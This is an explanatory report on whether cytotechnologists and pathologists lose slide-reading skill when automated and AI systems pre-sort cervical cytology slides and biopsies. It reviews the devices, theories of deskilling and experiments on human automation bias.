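# Do pathologists and cytotechnologists lose skill when machines pre-sort their slides?

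## How slides are read and what the machine takes over

Cervical screening checks women who have no symptoms for abnormal cells. A nurse or doctor takes a sample of cells from the cervix, and a laboratory spreads it on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist usually examines the slide under a microscope for changes that could turn into cancer years later. Cytotechnologists, called cytoscreeners in the UK, are laboratory professionals who specialise in reading cells. Suspicious slides go to a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue.

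Since the 1990s, laboratories have used machines to assess slides before pathologists and cytotechnologists do. Depending on the system, the machine ranks slides by how suspicious they look, clears some of them without human review, or selects which parts of a slide a person will look at. All of these are forms of machine pre-sorting, and AI now does the same for digital slides and biopsies. A qualified person still takes responsibility for the reported result (the sign-off), but may have seen only a small fraction of the slide, or none of it if the machine cleared it.

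People build and keep the skill of reading slides by reading slides, so anyone who hands part of the work to a machine may get worse at that part. It is hard to establish whether this happens, and the answer may well differ between machines, because they take over different parts of the work.

### From sample to signed report

In the older method, the nurse or doctor smears the cells from a spatula onto the glass, where blood and mucus can cover them. In liquid-based cytology, which UK laboratories adopted between 2003 and 2008, the cells first go into a vial of preservative. The laboratory then filters them onto the slide (ThinPrep) or concentrates them (SurePath), which gives a cleaner, more even layer. Finally, staff stain the slide so that the nuclei stand out.

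*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), the report of a randomised trial that collected samples in Greater Manchester from 2006 to 2009, describes the English routine of the time. A cytoscreener read the whole slide. If the result was negative, or the sample was too poor to judge, a colleague went over the slide again in about 90 seconds. If the cytoscreener suspected an abnormality, senior staff reviewed the slide and reported it. Similarly, in American laboratories the cytotechnologist signs off negative slides and a pathologist reviews the abnormal ones. Federal rules also require the laboratory to recheck a random share of the negatives. England has since begun testing samples first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes virtually all cervical cancer, so cytoscreeners read far fewer slides.

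Only about 6.7% of the 3.6 million women screened in England in 2008–9 had an abnormal result. For more than nine in ten women, the cytoscreener's reading was final apart from a quick second look, so there were few chances to notice a lapse in the cytoscreener's skill.

An abnormal cytology result calls for further examination but is not a diagnosis. In the Manchester trial, women with high-grade changes went straight to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, while those with low-grade changes went only if they tested positive for HPV. A doctor can take a biopsy during colposcopy. Pathologists grade precancer in the tissue as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3, and CIN2+ means grade 2 or worse, including cancer, confirmed by biopsy. Screening trials usually count CIN2+ lesions because doctors treat lesions from grade 2 upwards.

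Technicians embed the biopsy tissue in wax, cut very thin sections and stain them, and a pathologist reads the sections with no cytotechnologist screening them first. The cells are still in place, so the pathologist can see how much of the surface layer the abnormal ones have replaced, whereas on a cytology slide the cells lie loose. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011) point out in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* that a laboratory can cut another section from a tissue block but can seldom replace a cytology slide. Someone has also chosen where to take the biopsy, so part of the search is done before the pathologist starts. But a tiny focus of cancer is still easy to miss in a dozen prostate cores or in a lymph node.

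### Finding, interpreting, deciding

Reading a slide involves three jobs, which an experienced reader does almost at once.

One task is to find the cells that deserve attention. A scanned slide holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells, according to *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of a recent AI system. Only a handful may be abnormal. In full manual review, the reader moves the whole slide under the lens bit by bit, which can mean hundreds of fields of view (the area visible at one time).

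The reader then interprets the cells they have found. A large, dark nucleus with little cytoplasm around it is worrying, but inflammation and age also make cells look odd, and the reader has to tell these changes from the worrying ones.

The reader then has to decide how much suspicion is enough to report. Two people can agree that the same cells are slightly odd and still report them differently because one is more cautious. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a reader detects, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not flag. A reader who starts reporting on weaker suspicion will usually gain sensitivity and lose specificity without getting any better or worse at telling normal cells from abnormal ones.

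Figures from Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) show how far readers can differ with no machine involved. At one American laboratory, teams reading glass slides by hand detected 93.1% of the cases that were low-grade or worse and correctly classified 92.3% of the rest as less than low-grade. At another laboratory, the figures were 72.6% and 97.1%. This pattern would appear if the first laboratory's teams were more cautious, meaning readier to call a slide abnormal, but the two laboratories had different slides, so caution may not explain the whole gap. Anyone who looks at sensitivity alone could mistake a change in caution for a change in skill.

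Both measures also need a standard of truth, and studies use different ones. Cytyc's *Imaging System*, the labelling for a device discussed below, relied on a panel of three pathologists and counted as true any diagnosis on which two agreed. Kitchener and colleagues used CIN2+ on biopsy, which is a firmer standard, but women whose slides looked negative did not have biopsies, so nobody knows how many lesions every reading missed. Such trials can therefore report only relative sensitivity. If one method detects 90 cases of CIN2+ and another, applied to the same slides, detects 100, the first has a relative sensitivity of 0.90, whatever the true number of cases.

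Machine-assisted reading can miss disease because the machine fails to find abnormal cells or because the person misreads them, and Kitchener and colleagues devised a way to tell which had happened. They took slides from women with CIN2+ on which machine-assisted and manual reading disagreed. Two pathologists and the trial coordinator, who did not know either result, looked only at the fields that the machine had shown. If they saw abnormal cells there, the cytoscreener had misread them. If they too saw none, the machine had failed to find them. The review also included ten slides on which the two readings had agreed, so that the reviewers could not assume an error. Most of the cases that machine-assisted reading missed were misreadings, so interpretation remained difficult even when the machine did the searching.

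### Four kinds of pre-sorting

In the autumn of 1995 the FDA approved the first of these devices, AutoPap 300 QC and PAPNET, but laboratories could use them only to recheck smears that a person had already called negative (FDA, *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System*, 1996; FDA, *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System*, 1996). *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* recounts that laboratories using PAPNET sent their glass slides to a central scanning station, where neural networks picked out cells, and got the pictures back on tape or CD-ROM. PAPNET later left the US market. AutoPap's makers altered its algorithm, and in May 1998 the FDA approved it for initial screening, so the machine could now read slides before a person did. After a merger and name changes, it became the BD FocalPoint.

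**Ranking slides.** The AutoPap of 1998 scans each smear at low magnification to locate the cells, then at high magnification, and scores it for the likelihood of abnormality. The approval statement, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows the system to mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides "No Further Review", excluding slides that the laboratory considers high-risk. The laboratory can report the cleared slides as negative and file them unread. The system sorts the rest into five ranks, and a cytotechnologist gives each slide a full manual review. At least 15% of all slides get a second one. These are the highest-scoring slides among those the cytotechnologist called negative, where a missed abnormality is most likely.

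For a cleared slide the machine does all three jobs, and people only choose the setting. Heinrich Neumann, a German pathologist interviewed in *Giving cytotechs a breather on manual Pap test screening* (Southwick, 2002), set his machine to clear 25% of the slides it could analyse. Over one summer it cleared 23.7% of all 11,600 slides, and his staff still looked briefly at the cleared ones. Readers do all three jobs on every other slide, but they may have the machine's ranking in hand, as the cytotechnologists did in the laboratory that *Does Use of the AutoPap Assisted Primary Screener Improve Cytologic Diagnosis?* describes. Knowing that a slide ranks high could well make a reader more inclined to report it. But readers still search these slides themselves, and they mostly lose practice on the plainest normal slides. Of the four kinds, this one looks the least likely to erode the skill of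 searching.

**Guiding the reader to locations.** The ThinPrep Imaging System selects parts of each slide for a cytotechnologist to examine, but does not report any slide as normal without human review. It photographs the slide, measures features of the cells and the darkness of their nuclei, and stores the coordinates of 22 fields of view. The cytotechnologist then views the slide under a motorised microscope, pressing a key to move between fields. If nothing in the 22 fields looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist completes the report. If any field does, the cytotechnologist marks it and manually reviews the entire slide as the microscope moves across it. Cytyc also has the cytotechnologist use the selected fields to judge whether there is any infection and, usually, whether the sample holds enough cells. Hologic's *The ThinPrep Integrated Imager* describes a later version that combines the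 scanner and microscope in one instrument and keeps the same rule for when to review the entire slide.

CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) reported the American approval of the BD FocalPoint GS, which combines the two approaches. It ranks slides as AutoPap did, then directs the reader to 10 fields on each slide that needs review. Here too, the reader examines the whole slide if anything looks suspicious.

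With location guidance, the machine searches the slide and the cytotechnologist interprets the fields it selects. The cytotechnologist's threshold for suspicion matters more than before, because it now also determines whether anyone sees the rest of the slide. Cytotechnologists still review the whole slide manually when a field looks suspicious, and when the scanner cannot process a slide, as happened with 7.1% of slides in Cytyc's own study. When a suspicious field prompts the review, they already know there is something to find. Manual screeners spend all day searching whole slides with no hint and usually finding nothing, but users of these systems do this only on slides the scanner rejects. If any particular skill decays under location guidance, it will probably be this unprompted searching.

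**Choosing cells for a gallery.** Hologic's Genius system replaces the microscope for most cases. It scans the slide, and a neural network selects individual cells and clusters to display beside the image of the whole slide. According to FDA, the reader sees 30 images by default, in five rows of six, and can request six more per row, up to 60 in all. Each row shows one category of finding. The first four prioritize abnormal cells, and the last shows infectious organisms if there are any. The software also estimates the number of squamous cells, which helps the reader judge whether the sample is adequate.

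Hologic instructs users to look at every picture in the gallery, because the pictures are not ordered by importance. Readers may also view any part of the digital slide, and they should examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are still uncertain after the gallery. This rule is looser than the one for the 22 fields, where a single abnormal field leads to a full review. On its product page, *Genius Cervical AI*, Hologic advertises to laboratories that reviewers can make an interpretation from the gallery alone. The company has not evaluated how well people read the digital slide without the gallery.

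The machine does the search and begins the interpretation, since showing a cell in a row of similar abnormal cells suggests that it is abnormal too. The reader confirms or rejects that suggestion and decides what to report. The reader also now decides whether to review the full slide manually.

**Flagging and prioritising biopsies.** Software can score the day's scanned biopsies and move the likely cancers to the top of the list. It can also outline a suspicious region on the slide before the pathologist opens it, or wait until the pathologist has reached a diagnosis and flag the case only if its own result differs. In all three versions, the pathologist still reads every case and makes the diagnosis. Reordering the list takes over none of the three jobs, though a pathologist who knows that a case came from the top may look at it differently. An outline drawn beforehand takes over much of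 the finding. A flag raised afterwards leaves the first reading unaided, so it should affect skill differently even when the software is identical.

### What "deskilling" can mean

People use the word for at least four things, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

If abnormal cells lie outside the 22 fields and the cytotechnologist, seeing 22 clean ones, reports the slide as negative, that is reliance in the moment. Automation bias is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, or following the machine's wrong advice. Automation complacency is checking the machine's work less closely than one should because it is usually right. Either can harm a patient, but it does not mean that the person has lost any ability. The same cytotechnologist may find the cells without trouble when reading the same slide on an ordinary microscope the next morning.

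In this report, unaided performance is how accurately someone reads slides without the machine's help, and deskilling is a decline in unaided performance caused by working with the machine. In the example, the cytotechnologist goes back to the ordinary microscope and misses cells they would have caught a few years earlier.

Trainees who learn from galleries may never learn to search a slide. This is called never-skilling, and tracking their performance will not show it as a decline, because their skill was never higher.

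Finally, a job can come to require less skill even if the people doing it keep theirs. Cytotechnologists disagree about whether this has happened to their job. Dawn O'Brien, who used the ThinPrep Imaging System in a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, told Southwick that it made her work easier and less tiring. The cytoscreeners in Manchester generally found machine-assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read slides manually. More monotonous work might lead to deskilling through lack of practice, but the screeners' complaints don't measure how well they read slides.

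The test for deskilling follows from the definition. Measure readers' unaided performance before they start with the machine, measure it again after a period of use, and do the same with comparable readers who never used it. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

*(after − before, machine users) − (after − before, comparison group)*

Suppose that machine users' sensitivity when they read slides without it falls from 85% to 78%, while the comparison group's falls from 85% to 82%. The machine then accounts for four of the seven percentage points lost. The comparison group is needed because readers can change for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a new stain or a fall in the number of slides they see. Specificity should be compared in the same way, because a change in readers' caution could otherwise look like a loss of skill. Never-skilling has no earlier skill level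 to compare against, so the nearest equivalent is to train similar groups with and without the machine and then test both without it.

Nearly half the slides that Hologic enrolled in its study were abnormal. A reader who does well when expecting an abnormality on every other slide could still do poorly when expecting one on only one slide in fifteen.

Even large studies that compare machine-assisted with manual reading do not test whether readers lose skill, because they compare the methods at one point in time. Kitchener and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained eight cytoscreeners on the automated microscopes, and both those eight and their untrained colleagues went on reading slides by hand in the same laboratory. But the trial set out to measure lesions, costs, speed and staff satisfaction, not whether the eight came to perform differently from the others over three years.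 In the manufacturers' studies, Cytyc had each slide read by hand and then, 48 days later, with the imager, while Hologic's readers went from manual review to the imager and then to the AI gallery, with at least two weeks between rounds. Neither company added a last round in which the same people went back to reading by hand after months on the machine.

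## Theories of why reviewers might lose, keep or gain skill

The best-known argument that automation reduces human skill is about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered operators who watch an automatic process and take over by hand when it fails. Only part of her reasoning applies to reviewing slides.

### The operator and the rare failure

Bainbridge argued that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes watching for failures and dealing with them. But the operator no longer runs the process by hand, and unused skills deteriorate. These include physical skills, such as timing an adjustment, and knowledge. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. An experienced operator who has spent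 years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when an alarm sounds. Alarms also tend to sound when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill to handle than routine operation.

Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Where alarms are frequent, operators stay in practice by doing their jobs.

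Cytotechnologists who use the ThinPrep Imaging System still judge cells on every slide, so the argument applies mainly to their skill at searching. In one respect they are worse off than the plant operator, because they have no alarm. If the imager leaves the abnormal cells out of its 22 fields, nothing alerts the cytotechnologist to search the rest of the slide, and even excellent searching skill would go unused.

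Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in cytology, where people learn largely on the job. *Cytotechnologists education and work in Finland* found that 71% of survey respondents had learned their cytology through internship training. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because every cell on a smear is unique and a teacher cannot give a whole class identical slides. *Making the Pap Smear into the 'Right Tool' for the Job* (Casper and Clarke, 1998), a history of American cervical screening, quotes a cytologist's view that individuals therefore have to train individuals. Never-skilling would become more likely once teachers also worked from a gallery.

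El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) similarly argue in *Deskilling dilemma* that young doctors who always have prompts while learning perform well until the prompts are missing or misleading. The article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that systematic evidence on AI and deskilling is limited.

Bainbridge also speculated that an operator may learn little from a display that takes no thought to understand, because memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Hologic's gallery looks like such a display, with the suspicious cells already picked out and sorted into rows, but the idea that reviewers may learn little from it is still speculation.

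### How fast unused skills fade

Later reviews estimate how fast unused skills fade, which Bainbridge did not. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. The loss grew from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then perform about as well as someone at the 8th percentile did at the end of training.

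A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills with a physical component. After about 6.5 months without using a skill, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training, so someone who had improved from 60% to 90% correct would be back at 75%. Losing half of their gain in speed took about 13 months.

Slide reading is hard to place among the tasks in these reviews. Arthur and colleagues found that cognitive tasks fade faster than physical ones, and that accuracy fades faster than speed. Slide reading is cognitive by their definition, since it consists of perceiving and deciding, and accuracy matters most to patients, which suggests fast decay. However, people lost less skill on natural tasks than on artificial ones, and less when tested on recognition rather than recall. Earlier reviews had also named overlearning, or practice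 well beyond initial competence, as the most important protection against skill loss. The Finnish cytotechnologists had been screening for 15 years on average, and 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed came from laboratory studies, which can hardly reproduce that much practice.

These rates also mostly describe people who stopped using a skill altogether, whereas machine pre-sorting only reduces its use. ThinPrep users, for instance, still search the slides that the scanner rejects, about one in fourteen in Cytyc's study, so "6.5 months" is not a reliable forecast for them. The research does support the predictions that searching should fade before interpretation and that recently trained staff should lose more skill than veterans.

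### Lapses of attention

Reviewers can miss more abnormal cells without having forgotten how to find them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for limited attention. People can easily give less attention to a task that a machine usually does well.

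The theory fits slide reading only loosely, because a cytotechnologist works on one slide at a time. But looking further at one slide still takes time from the next. Under Hologic's rule, the reader decides whether to look beyond the gallery, and a reader with a full tray and a reliable machine has good reason to move on.

If reviewers are less accurate because of how they divide their attention, their accuracy should recover as soon as they search whole slides without the machine, but if they have lost skill through disuse, it should stay low until they have practised. This is the clearest way to tell the two explanations apart. Both can be true of the same person, because someone who stops looking beyond the selected fields out of complacency also stops practising the search.

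### Who controls the work

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators working at night took back control of the process whenever no manager was there. She thought operators value skill partly because it assures them they could take over and partly because it gives them status, and a job reduced to monitoring takes away both.

Sociologists often call this kind of change in the job "deskilling", a usage that goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). *Defending Marx and Braverman* summarises the book as arguing that employers use scientific advances to separate the planning of work from its execution, and so gain control over the people who carry it out. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* summarises it as saying that work may look cleaner and more automated while becoming less skilled and more intensive. On this account, workers are deskilled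 when the job no longer requires their abilities or lets them decide how to use them.

Critics such as the sociologist Michael Burawoy answered that employers also organise and control work in other ways, which vary with time and place. Braverman himself was more careful than many of his followers. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he thought it too simple to claim that capitalism steadily pushes workers into simpler tasks.

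Cytotechnologists fit the theory poorly because the work of reading slides was divided between technicians and pathologists long before any machine could do it. Casper and Clarke recount that pathologists of the 1940s resisted the smear, partly because they lacked time to search so many normal slides for a positive one. In the 1950s the physician Emerson Day proposed that technicians screen the slides and pass only abnormal ones to a pathologist. Most of these technicians were women on low pay. Yet Ruth Graham, a prominent cytologist, wrote in 1956 that a negative diagnosis was entirely the technician's responsibility. Casper and Clarke describe the result as high responsibility with little or no autonomy, and they treat automation as another attempt to make the same work faster and cheaper.

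Technicians also faced pressure to work quickly when no machines were involved. By the 1980s, some American laboratories, nicknamed "Pap mills", paid technicians by the slide. These technicians often read 200 or more slides a day, although the professional society recommended no more than 90.

Cytotechnologists never made the whole diagnosis, but they chose where to look on a slide and had the authority to call it negative. The imager takes over most of the choice of where to look, and AutoPap takes over the authority to call a slide negative for up to a quarter of slides. Accuracy tests would not detect either loss. Casper and Clarke's history is good evidence of what the job was like earlier, but it ends around 1995, before machines screened slides first, so it cannot show how they changed the work. The two sociologists also openly side with patients rather than laboratories.

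### How reviewers might improve

Manual screening was never an ideal way to practise. Graham warned that a technician can easily keep moving the slide while thinking of something else and "never really see any of the cells", and she said this happened to everyone. The argument that machines could improve reviewers' skill starts from the premise that removing empty fields leaves more attention for cells that need judgement. That premise is in some doubt, because the cytoscreeners in Manchester found machine-assisted work more monotonous.

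Another premise is that pre-sorting concentrates the abnormal material. The degree of concentration depends on the machine. If a ranking system had cleared a quarter of England's slides in 2008–9 and all of those were normal, the abnormal share of the slides left to review would have risen only from 6.7% to 8.9%. Galleries concentrate abnormal material far more, because they pick out the most suspicious cells on each slide. On a normal slide, many of these will be lookalikes, such as inflamed cells. Telling lookalikes from precancer is the core of interpretation, and a gallery reader could practise it all day. But pre-sorting doesn't increase the number of women with precancer, so reviewers will see more true cases only if the laboratory gives each of them more slides.

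Practice also teaches little unless people learn whether they were right, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. Casper and Clarke report that clinicians and laboratories agree better about smears when they regularly discuss particular cases and what later biopsies showed. If a laboratory's managers put the time a machine saves into such discussions and into difficult slides, interpretation might well improve. They could equally use it to raise the daily quota. The theory that reviewers gain skill therefore depends on who controls the work, which is the question Braverman raised.

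The idea that automation frees people to think has some support. Bainbridge described a study in which pilots on autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, but less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also acknowledge that AI can free clinicians for complex work and help teach them, but neither their point nor Bainbridge's concerns reading slides.

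Cytotechnologists seem to want broader work. *Redefining Cytotechnologist Practice in Sweden* (Basic, Stacke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the country's cytology laboratories after a switch to testing for HPV first had cut the volume of cervical slides by more than half. Among cytotechnologists, 93% were interested in expanded roles, but only 30% had taken on new responsibilities, and 19% intended to leave within a year. Less screening evidently does not lead to broader work by itself. No laboratory reported using AI, so the job can also change drastically without it.

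### When the disease category changes

All these theories assume that the thing to be recognised stays the same. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, questions that assumption for precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk to choose treatment. Doctors learn to recognise diseases through fairly stable categories. When medicine redraws those categories, a doctor may still have all of the old skill but find that it doesn't fit the new ones. Germenis calls this deskilling "ontological" because the change is in what counts as the disease.

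One of Germenis's examples is residual disease after treatment for a blood cancer. The patient is in remission by the usual criteria, but a sensitive molecular test still detects malignant material. The doctor has to act on a result that is neither a relapse nor clean. More practice without AI would not help, because it would restore the skill of applying the usual criteria. Germenis does not call that skill obsolete, because it is still necessary.

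Cervical screening offers a partial parallel. Casper and Clarke list six classification systems introduced between about 1923 and 1988, with three, four, five, seven, six and five categories in turn. Most of these changes look like new labels, which people can learn, and Germenis explicitly excludes ordinary updating. HPV testing comes closer to what he has in mind. A woman can carry the virus while all her cells look normal, so a positive test can indicate a risk that no reader could see on the slide. But HPV testing doesn't change how the cells look, so readers can still use their existing skill to interpret them.

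If laboratories change what they count as abnormal between two tests, a reader's score can fall even if the reader has lost no skill. A comparison group keeps researchers from mistaking that fall for lost skill only if everyone reads comparable slides and the researchers score all the readings by the same standard.

### What each theory predicts

The disuse and enrichment theories both imply that reviewers may get worse at searching slides without machine help. Skill at interpretation should hold steady under the disuse theory but improve under the enrichment theory. The attention theory predicts no lasting change in either skill. The predictions below are inferences about slide reading from these general theories.

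| Theory | Finding abnormal cells | Interpreting them | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Unaided searching declines and stays low until people practise again | Little change while people judge cells every day | Never learn to search whole slides; may struggle without a gallery |
| Attention | More misses with the machine on; normal performance once it is off | More wrong suggestions accepted with the machine on; unaided judgement holds | No lasting gap caused by inattention alone |
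| Control of the job | Ability may survive, but reviewers have less say over where they look and how fast | Ability may survive, but reviewers have less authority to decide | Employers offer shorter, narrower training |
| Enrichment | May weaken | Unaided judgement improves if reviewers get feedback and time | Learn to interpret faster from concentrated examples |
| Ontological deskilling | Familiar cells remain as easy to find | Scores hold on old categories and drop on new ones | Fewer old habits to unlearn, but less stable categories to learn from |

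A single accuracy score could stay the same while readers lose one skill and gain another. Suppose that after two years with a machine, a group reading unaided overlooks five more abnormal slides in every hundred but misjudges five fewer. Its sensitivity is unchanged, but its members have become worse at finding abnormal cells and better at interpreting them. To detect this, researchers would have to go back to each missed slide and establish whether the reader had seen the abnormal cells.

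## Experiments on accepting wrong machine advice

If automation complacency comes from how people divide their attention, people should overlook even those machine mistakes they could have caught unaided. Psychologists were testing this with simplified flight simulators by the early 1990s, and a German group recently ran a related experiment with pathologists.

### Monitoring a machine that sometimes fails

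Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these. Participants tracked a moving target with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at the right level while software monitored four meters for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software fixed it. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key.

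For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels. Both groups had detected malfunctions well in manual practice. Once the software took over, the group with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the group with constant reliability caught far fewer. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that people who use a machine that always behaves the same way form a fixed view of it early on and stop checking.

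The experiment found no difference between constant high and constant low reliability, although one would expect people to watch software that misses seven malfunctions in sixteen more closely than software that misses two. Each of these subgroups had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This adds to the doubt that the attention theory fits cytotechnologists, who have only one slide in front of them. But checking whether an imager has left something out of its 22 fields means searching the rest of the slide, which takes much more work than glancing at a meter. People could neglect such a laborious check even with nothing else to do.

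In the 1992 study, the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the final session. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group. That looks a little like lost skill, but the researchers staged the shutdown as a catastrophic failure rather than a planned return to manual work, so participants may still have been relying on the software.

The other result comes from a separate experiment in the same report, which resembles a short deskilling test. Participants worked manually for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then manually again, and they repeated this cycle four times. A comparison group never had the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual work. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes of automation is hardly long enough to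 lose a skill.

### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. It divides the bias into errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag) and errors of commission (following its wrong advice). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

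Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced most events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

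| Correct responses, on average | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 occasions with wrong advice | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" comes from subtraction and is unsurprising, because students without the aid had no wrong advice to follow. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

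According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) concluded that the gap was cause for alarm about cockpit design. But the unaided students did better only where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students where the aid was right, and about six fewer where it was wrong. If their behavior had stayed the same, their overall advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. A simple total also treats every error as equally bad, but in cervical screening, missing a precancer is much worse than looking at a normal slide twice.

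The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so the students may have erred because they handed over the job rather than because they overrated the machine. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against calling all such behaviour "over-reliance", because several mechanisms can produce it and training addresses only some of them.

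Skitka also reports an experiment with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors, although the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to do. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reduce errors either, nor did telling students that they must verify. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, but this experiment suggests that it can reduce errors of commission. Errors of omission are the bigger worry with location guidance, which gives no alarm when it fails.

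### Pathologists and an imperfect AI

Students in a simulator have little expertise and little at stake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one other staff member who works with pathology samples. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience.

The participants had to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this before genetic testing, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. They usually estimate by eye and often disagree.

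Each expert first judged 20 image patches alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same patches with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the patches came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI and were not invented for the experiment. They were highly accurate on about half the patches and substantially wrong on the rest.

Without the countdown, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points unaided to 11.7 with the AI, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain some of this improvement.

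To count overturned judgments, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which is what direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (6.8%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also wrong. In another 29, a correct AI estimate moved an expert to the correct side. So when experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right. Their average error still fell because it also reflects small improvements far from the threshold.

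The 6.8% is a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so that bad advice had no correct judgment to overturn. Experts who were right and faced a wrong AI must therefore have switched to its answer more than 6.8% of the time. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, but that was only about 4% of all 100 events. Because the 65% counts only cases with wrong advice and the 6.8% counts all judgments, the gap between them is not evidence that pathologists resist bad advice ten times better than students do.

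The figure could also overstate the AI's influence, because someone who estimates 22% today may well estimate 28% in two weeks with no AI involved. The experiment had no group that judged the patches twice without the AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

### How much weight the experts gave the AI

Researchers who study advice often measure its influence with a simple formula:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

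Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the true figure is 18%, moving even halfway to the AI's estimate has taken this pathologist across the 25% threshold and turned a correct judgment into a wrong one.

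The formula gives a negative result when people move away from the advice and no result when their first estimate equals it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version whose result always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. The average was 0.51. But this version ignores direction. If the pathologist in the example had gone down to 10%, the original formula would give −0.5, and the adjusted one would give 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. Some of what looks like reliance may therefore be ordinary inconsistency between an expert's two readings.

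The researchers also fitted a statistical model that does take direction into account. It gave the experts' first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 where it was closer to the truth than the expert had been, and 0.30 where it was further away. The experts apparently could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still influenced them. Even these weights may exaggerate the AI's influence, since a careful second look would also move an expert towards the truth, and so towards an accurate AI's estimate.

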